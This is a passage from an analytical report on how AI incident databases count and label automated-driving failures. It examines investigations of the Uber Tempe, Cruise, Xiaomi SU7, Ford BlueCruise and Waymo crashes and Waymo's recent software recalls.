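The exclusion came too late to affect the statistics, so the 75 incidents used for the correlation and the kappa still include Tesla cases. Some of the mismatch with California's records therefore probably comes from comparing different kinds of system. Excluding Tesla also limits how far the experts' conclusions apply. MIT's category covers both Level 2 cars and robotaxis that steer into barriers, but a history without Tesla leaves out some of the best-known driving failures in the database. The paper suggests that driver assistance may be a better test of the six phases because its record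 of incidents is denser.

### One failure or many

The counts in these comparisons depend on what editors treat as one event. Software makes that harder to decide, because thousands of cars can run the same program and fail in the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 750 incidents to describe the cases that editors find hardest.

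The database has one entry for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and another for a Tesla whose sudden braking allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel. It also has a single entry for a regulator's investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, so a count of incidents gives all of those accidents together the same weight as the mistake about the moon. News reports and investigations often group such crashes without giving the details an editor would need to separate them.

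Editors can mark an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms, so they don't have to research every repetition in full. Atherton and McGregor also allow a whole campaign to have one record alongside separate records for events within it. This makes individual events easier to find, but an analyst who adds up all the records may count some events twice.

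Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem. For vehicles, the best answer depends on the purpose of the count. Someone estimating harm needs every crash, while an engineer looking for distinct weaknesses may need only one good record of each weakness and the number of times it has recurred.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to do the grouping. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models filter out unrelated stories and sort the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. If a story's articles receive different labels, the system uses the most common one. Another model then determines whether the story belongs with an event already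 recorded.

The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that the system is likely to treat anything published later as a separate event. This suits stories that the press soon drops, but a serious crash may lead to an investigation, a lawsuit and a recall over several years, and each could become a new entry. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally add reports of all of them to the entry for the original crash.

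The OECD monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database because it is automated and has a wider scope. In September 2026, it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. One was a public warning by China's minister of state security that foreign actors were exploiting AI, although according to the entry no direct harm had occurred. The monitor's total therefore can't be compared with the AI Incident Database's, and an increase may reflect more discussion of AI as well as more failures.

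### Labels for risks and labels for harm

MIT built its scheme from papers about what might go wrong, and Sidhu and colleagues ask how to reconcile such categories with records of past events. A paper about risk can start from a cause, such as poor robustness, and describe the harm that may follow. Incident reports start from the harm and often leave out the cause, so a coder has to infer something about how the system failed before choosing 7.3.

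Paeth and colleagues point out that some of the missing facts are unavailable to the public and others cannot be obtained by anyone. A company may keep its logs private, or the logs may be lost or may never have recorded the input that mattered. Even mandatory reporting would leave some gaps. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, either. Because 7.3 requires fewer assumptions than a label such as misaligned goals, it can become the default for unexplained failures, which would inflate its count.

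Another approach is to label the harm and leave the cause to a separate scheme. A taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage, like the ruined concrete in San Francisco. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly and may depend on social norms. The taxonomy also distinguishes harm that occurred from near misses and from issues that have not yet led to an event.

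These questions are closer to what a news report contains, but annotators still answered them differently. CSET's developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures, which reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues attribute some of the remaining variation to annotators' cultural and personal experience. Intangible harm was especially difficult because annotators often couldn't tell whether it had happened or was only possible.

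Sidhu and colleagues see a use for several taxonomies in one database. They are more worried about conflicting definitions of an incident, because a law's definition determines what a company must report. Several taxonomies can label the same crash without conflict. For example, MIT's taxonomy could identify a lack of capability or robustness, the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme could add the likely technical cause, and CSET's taxonomy could record whether anyone was hurt.

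That argument works well for a single incident but less well for statistics. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had labels for goals, methods and failures, so at most 188 could have had both sets. That is too few to show reliably which technical causes lead to which harms in a field as narrow as driving. Automated labelling could add the missing labels, since Mylius designed his tool partly to apply new taxonomies to old incidents. Each new set of labels would have to be checked separately against human reviewers' labels, on far more than 10 incidents.

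## What crash investigations found

Someone reading an incident record can usually learn that a car hit someone but has to guess why. Crash investigators can often learn more about the cause, because they can read the car's data, measure the road and question the people involved. In a few cases they have reconstructed the whole sequence of events from the first detection to the impact, so a coder can label the cause without inferring it from headlines.

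The records vary in quality. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has published full reports on a crash involving an Uber test car and two involving Fords. Cruise hired its own investigators. For a Xiaomi crash in China, the main evidence is the company's own logs. For a recent Waymo crash, the NTSB has released only a preliminary account.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

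At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline based on the car's data and camera footage.

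Uber's software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. The "other" class had no goal, so the software treated objects in it as standing still. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

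| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
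| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

Uber's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept discarding her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving sideways into its lane. A benchmark that tests detectors in fog and snow might have missed this fault, which came after detection, because such benchmarks mostly score how well a system finds and locates objects.

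The software also delayed braking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking beyond Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of increase. In such emergencies, the software was designed to hold off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

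After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each part mattered. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was doing 43 mph about 22 m from the point of impact. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at once, the impact speed would have been:

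√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

The real gain would have been smaller, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that force. But with 2.5 seconds left, the car was about 48 m away, and steady braking at 4 to 5 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The lost tracking history therefore probably contributed more to the crash than the one-second delay, since a correct prediction would have avoided the emergency altogether.

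The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are a best case.

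The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

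The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine nearly always works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that the test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

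The first three of the four coding questions are fairly easy to answer. Nobody attacked the car, and investigators found no broken part. The route was within Uber's limits for testing, which excluded heavy rain and snow but not darkness. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which makes this an insufficiency of specification. Pedestrians were not rare on that stretch either. The city counted 66 there in one day, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. The Tempe crash therefore looks like a capability failure in ordinary conditions, and 7.3 is the right main label. Overreliance (5.1) is a strong second label if a company's own test operator counts as a user.

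The fourth question is whether the developers had designed the behaviour. Uber chose the one-second delay and chose not to have the car brake hard merely to soften an impact. But its engineers expected the operator to step in, so the death was not an expected outcome in MIT's sense. The intent label is still "unintentional", though a good record would also mention both design choices.

### Whether a test car counts as deployed

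The timing label is hard to apply to the Tempe crash. Uber's car carried only an employee and ran software that the NTSB calls developmental. Because it had no end users, the crash counts as pre-deployment under a literal reading of MIT's definition of deployment.

That reading has some merit. A company that tests unfinished software expects errors, so the safety of the test depends mainly on the precautions around the software. The NTSB directed its recommendations at those precautions. For example, it asked Arizona to require companies that want to test to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. A "pre-deployment" label draws attention to such remedies.

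Filtering a dataset for post-deployment incidents to find out how AI systems have harmed the public would leave out the death on a public road in Tempe, which investigators have documented in unusual detail. The woman who died faced the same risk as she would have from a finished product.

The literal reading also separates cases that would look the same to a bystander. Tesla's rolling-stop software was called "Beta", but it counts as deployed because customers used it. A robotaxi carrying a paying passenger and a safety driver would be post-deployment, but the same car driving down the same street the next day with only an engineer inside would be pre-deployment.

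A coder could redefine deployment as any use on public roads, but then the label would no longer separate tests from products. Choosing "other" would avoid the problem but add no information. It seems better to keep the literal code and add a separate field for whether members of the public were exposed. The AI Incident Database would include the crash either way, since its definition of an incident does not depend on deployment.

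### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise's case rests on two linked reports that the company commissioned. Cruise said it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) objected that the published version of Exponent's analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent was known for working with defendants. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, did an independent analysis, but he based it on the published reports, so the underlying data still came from Cruise.

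Secondhand accounts of these investigations may be unreliable. Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, read five news stories about it and concluded that four of the writers had probably not read the report.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. Until then, the robotaxi had detected, classified and tracked her accurately, according to the summary of Exponent's findings in IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Smart Cities Dive reports that the robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

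According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent traced the second movement to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

The car dragged the woman during a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed for safety. After a fault or a collision, an automated car is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", which often means stopping out of the way of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision but extremely dangerous when a person is under the car. In ISO 21448 terms, the insufficiency was the software's inability to distinguish these two situations, and the triggering condition was the way the woman was thrown into the road.

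Koopman finds more faults than the three Exponent named. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the woman, but its software could not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to strike her. After that collision, the software lost track of her. When the robotaxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian. Her legs were partly visible to one camera, but the software still did not detect that the car was dragging her.

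The evidence for the dragging is stronger than the evidence that the car could have avoided the first impact. The car demonstrably dragged the pedestrian, but whether it could have avoided the impact depends on how early a good driver would have seen trouble coming in the next lane. Koopman also proposes a simple remedy for the dragging, which is for the car to wait after hitting a pedestrian until a remote worker confirms that it is safe to move. He adds that a safety driver in the car would have prevented the dragging.

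In both Tempe and San Francisco, the system detected a person and then lost information it needed about her. Tests that score each moment of a drive separately are poorly suited to finding this weakness.

A coder should divide the Cruise case into parts. A human driver caused the first collision, and nothing suggests AI played a role in it. The dragging belongs in 7.3, with the labels AI, unintentional and post-deployment. "Capability failure" is probably a better description of it than "robustness failure", because Koopman's account suggests the car had no working means of detecting a person trapped underneath in any weather or light.

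On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said it did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise maintained that it had tried to share the full 45-second video. Electrek's *Here’s what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports the explanation that only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues". Koopman notes that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

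Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The chief executive resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). None of this belongs in 7.3, because people decided what to disclose, and even a perfectly capable car would not have changed that. A coder who worked only from stories about the suspended permits could easily merge the disclosure failure and the software fault into one record with "human" as the cause, which would remove the software fault from the data.

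### Driver assistance in Anhui, Texas and Pennsylvania

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, in China's Anhui province. Three university students died, Shen reports for the news site Jiemian. The car was using a driver-assistance feature that handles speed, lane changes and ramps on expressways.

KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* describes the crash using logs that Xiaomi released. Xiaomi said the crash happened in a roadworks zone. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when the system warned of an obstacle ahead. The driver took over within a second, and about three seconds later the car hit a barrier at 97 km/h.

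If those rounded times are correct, the warning came about 120 m before the impact. Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops a car from 116 km/h in about 74 m, which left the driver roughly a second and a half to understand the warning and press the brake. A driver already watching the road might have managed that, and might well have noticed the roadworks before any warning, but one looking elsewhere had little chance. According to *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (Liu, 2025), the driver was not the car's owner, so unfamiliarity with the feature may also have played a part.

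OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deaths to a "malfunction" of the system, but the published logs don't establish that. The system may have worked as Xiaomi designed it and detected the obstacle too late for the car's speed. Tongling's authorities set up an investigation team, and when Xiaomi released more logs in April 2025, CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi discloses logs after SU7’s fatal crash that killed 3 students* (2025) said official findings were still to come. None appear to be public. Both 7.3 and 5.1 therefore remain "potential" labels, and the evidence is too limited to rank them.

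The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that ran into stationary vehicles at night in early 2024. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, the other Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and both of their drivers died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

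The NTSB found that drivers relied too much on the automation in both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. Collision Repair Mag quotes the agency's probable cause for San Antonio, which says the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone.

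But NTSB also found that both situations were "likely outside the capabilities" of the Fords' collision-avoidance systems. Stopped cars on a motorway at night are uncommon but not extraordinary, and in each case a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around them moments earlier. So the crashes involved both overreliance by the drivers and a lack of capability in the cars.

The driver-monitoring system also had gaps. A brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look at a screen most of the time without setting off an alert. It also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford counted on this system to keep drivers from relying too heavily on the automation, and its limits are also a lack of capability.

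NTSB also put some of the responsibility on Ford. In its probable cause for the Philadelphia crash, it cited as a contributing factor the company's poor integration of its speed-management and automation systems, which let the driver go far over the speed limit in a work zone. The best record for both Ford crashes lists 5.1 as the main label and 7.3 as the second, each marked "known". The first news reports alone did not provide enough evidence to justify either mark.

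### Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

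The NTSB's account does not include the speed at impact. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes a statement from Waymo that the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

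A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph, so the difference between those speeds matters a good deal for injury. But a short delay in braking is enough to produce it. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's car needs about 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, while the modelled human slows from 17 to 14 mph in the last 1.3 m before impact. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 m later, or about 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. A computer could quite plausibly react that much sooner.

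The comparison also assumes that the human approaches at the same speed, but a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might go slower. By the same arithmetic, a driver at 12 mph who reacted 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's car would have almost stopped by the time they reached the girl. Waymo's claim may therefore be true about reactions, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been going slower.

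Fox News reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child near a school used appropriate caution given the school and the children around it. NHTSA's opening summary mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports Waymo's view that the car performed exactly as planned. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard.

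A smaller dispute concerns the speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, because part of the school zone has a 15 mph limit. NTSB places the crash about 40 feet (12 m) past that part, where the limit is 25 mph. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so the robotaxi had only just left the slower section. The preliminary account does not give its speed there, but exceeding the limit by 2 mph would matter less than whether 17 mph was appropriate for the conditions.

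NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have reached a conclusion either. NHTSA sent Waymo 12 requests, including ones about how its cars identify school zones and detect groups of children. Only the questions are legible in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) covers a separate NHTSA inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

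Investigators have not yet determined whether the software should have slowed down near the queue of cars and the children. If it should have, its specification was insufficient and 7.3 fits. If 17 mph was reasonable, the car did its task about as well as physics allowed, and it is hard to name a capability it lacked.

If Waymo is right that an attentive human would also have hit the girl, and harder, the event may fail the AI Incident Database's but-for test and not qualify as an AI incident. An editor should probably still record it, because the database covers alleged harm and the only support for the claim so far comes from Waymo, which operates the car. Post-deployment is the only causal label that is certain, since the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger.

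### Whether "AI" as a cause hides the managers

Some critics object to naming an AI system as the cause of a crash, because people decide when the software is ready for the road. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what the machine did.

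The Tempe crash fits her description fairly well, though not perfectly. NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. The operator had real control, since she could have braked, and she was watching television. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly. She had completed that route in autonomous mode 73 times. If her last two shifts were typical, she worked many late shifts alone in the car. Almost nobody checked the footage of her at work.

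Elish was writing about people who take the blame, but a machine can take it too. If the record for Tempe gives the cause as "AI", a reader learns nothing about the managers who removed the second operator, and if it says "human", the reader will probably think of the woman at the wheel instead. For Cruise, the "AI" label leaves out the decision to run the cars without a safety driver while the technology was still in development, which Koopman criticises.

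The usual reply is that a technical label need not assign responsibility. Category 7.3 means that a system could not do its task, and an engineer can fix the path prediction without first settling who deserves punishment. Accident investigators work on this principle. NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its practice partly supports its statement. It identified the operator as the probable cause in Tempe, but addressed all its recommendations to organisations: NHTSA, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators, and Uber.

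That defence works for the subdomain but less well for MIT's entity label, because coders take the main cause as their source presents it. A coder would enter "AI" for Tempe if the source were a news story headed "self-driving car kills pedestrian", but "human" if it were the NTSB's finding of probable cause.

Critics are right that the entity label is a poor guide to responsibility, and that adding up the "AI" entries would not show how often companies were blameless. But this doesn't justify replacing 7.3 with a label about management. If Tempe's record said only "inadequate safety culture", an engineer at another company would not learn that discarding an object's history whenever its class changes can kill someone. A more useful record would put the technical failure in one field and the company's decisions in another. The AI Incident Database already tags the developer and the operator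 of each system, so readers can at least see whose decisions to examine.

### How much one crash can prove

A single investigation can establish that a weakness exists and has caused harm at least once, but not how often it causes harm. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop where it happened about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every trip was complete. With one death observed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.03 to 5.6. The true rate could be anywhere between roughly one death in 22 million miles and one in 100,000. Even that range overstates what the data can show, because the route attracts attention only because someone died on it.

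Investigators also choose their cases, and they tend to choose those involving deaths, children or new technology. The Tempe crash was not typical of what happened to Uber's test cars. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, most often from behind.

A case report also cannot prove that a repair works. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own claim about the one scenario its engineers had every reason to get right. The classifier might fail in some other way on a pedestrian with a pushchair, or on two people carrying a sofa.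 To find out, someone would have to look for the same weakness in other scenes and across the rest of the fleet.

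## What recalls and defect investigations show

Crash investigators study one event, while defect investigators try to find out whether the same thing could happen in every vehicle of that design. In the United States, NHTSA investigates defects and publishes many of its questions to manufacturers, along with the reports they file when they recall a vehicle. Waymo filed five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026. Readers can go through them in order to check whether a failure came back after the company had repaired it.

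### What counts as a defect

Under US law, a vehicle defect includes any defect in performance, construction, a component or a material, so a car can be defective even if every part matches its drawings. The manufacturer must recall the vehicle if the defect is related to safety, which the statute defines as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal operation, meaning more than a trivial number, is enough to show a defect. The court also counted failures caused by foreseeable owner abuse.

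This definition isn't specific to AI. A cracked wheel and a neural network that fails to detect a chain across a driveway can both be safety defects. NHTSA listed one of Waymo's recalls under self-driving software, but that entry only identifies the component. A recall therefore doesn't show whether an event belongs in category 7.3. For example, Tesla's rolling stops led to a recall even though the software worked as Tesla intended.

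A manufacturer has to notify NHTSA once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that this applies even if the company has already fixed the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo finished updating the cars in December 2024 and filed the recall, for 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025. Companies often call such recalls voluntary, which means only that NHTSA did not order them.

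### Recalling cars that the company already owns

When a carmaker recalls a family car, the owner receives a letter and often has to visit a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can install new software itself, and the cars usually stay in service in the meantime. The figure in a headline about a recall of 3,871 robotaxis includes every car that ran the faulty software, even if the fault showed up in only a few.

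Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews events and can, within a day or so, restrict where the cars drive. Its Safety Board decides, often weeks later, whether to file a recall. By the time the filing is public, the restriction is already in force and the repair may be finished, so the filing date doesn't reliably show when the danger began or ended. Press accounts also disagree about dates, partly because one recall can have several. Waymo's construction-zone report is dated 12 June 2026 in NHTSA's acknowledgement, 17 June on the published form and 2 July on the amended version.

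Waymo's first recall came in early 2024, after two of its cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, as The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as the sixth, which would make the two from November the seventh and eighth. The five most recent are:

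| Filed | Vehicles | Triggering condition | Interim restriction | Final remedy | Recurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school bus with flashing lights or extended stop arm | None in the filing | Software, 5–17 November 2025 | Yes; NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Limits by weather and place from 20 April | Still in development at filing | Not established |
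| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | Freeway limits in April and again in May | Software, 16–29 June 2026 | Yes; 11 closed-lane entries from 1 October to 9 November |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lane | Narrower operations from 6 November, then no freeway trips | Still in development | Three entries on 9 November, after the first restriction |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Police officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | None reported | Software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 | Not established |

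The first three rows are based on Waymo's filings. The last two are based on press accounts of filings 26E086 and 26E087, including Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which is the source for the number of vehicles.

### The school-bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the most informative filing of the series.

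Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do next, and by mid-September most of the fleet was running it. Combined with the older feature, the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat the car as blocking a school bus, so the car moved off to clear the way while the bus was still loading or unloading.

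The car had detected the bus, and no sensor failed. In ISO 21448 terms, this was a functional insufficiency that appeared when one part of the software changed and another did not. It was also a capability failure, since stopped school buses are common on city streets. Waymo reports that the behaviour first appeared with the August release, so an update had removed an ability the fleet had before.

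The first event Waymo links to the fault happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

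Waymo believed that the update had "meaningfully improved performance", according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). But Austin's school district complained, in a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, that five violations had occurred after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November. The update's 12-day rollout began that day, so some of those cars may not have had it yet.

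### School buses after the repair

A slow rollout cannot explain a later incident in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hitting anyone.

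This was a different failure from the one Waymo had repaired. In the autumn, cars drove on because the software treated them as being in the bus's way. In January, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, so a coder who followed MIT's rules could reasonably enter "human" as the main cause. But the morning was clear and the bus's lights were flashing. Software that needs help to recognise those signals arguably lacks a capability, and the remote assistant was supposed to make up for that. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

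NHTSA opened a formal query into the repair on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

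The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas schools were in session for roughly nine of the months between the repair and NHTSA's query. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before and 25 in the nine months after, for example, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.8, or by 72%. These numbers are invented, and the real improvement could be smaller or nonexistent. A lower rate might still not satisfy NHTSA, because the cars should not pass stopped school buses at all.

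Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is some evidence of progress, especially since Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars. The evidence is limited, though, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues one. The event of 22 September 2025 led to no citation, and schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations, about twice the 12 citations in Waymo's filing. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Waymo and NHTSA may both be right if most of the later incidents happened between November and March.

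### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove in. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as a tendency to slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

Better cameras or lidar would probably not have prevented this, because the system had already detected the hazard. Its response was wrong.

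Waymo changed its operations the same day, using weather controls and new map data to keep cars away from high-speed roads that were likely to flood. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the San Antonio service was still suspended when the recall became public. Waymo did not yet have a permanent repair, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report.

Waymo's filing lists only one event. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, 16 days earlier. Waymo may have left it out because it happened on a slower street and the defect concerns faster roads, but the filing doesn't include a reason. The number of failures listed in a recall filing is best treated as a minimum.

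### Construction zones, and a first repair that did not carry over

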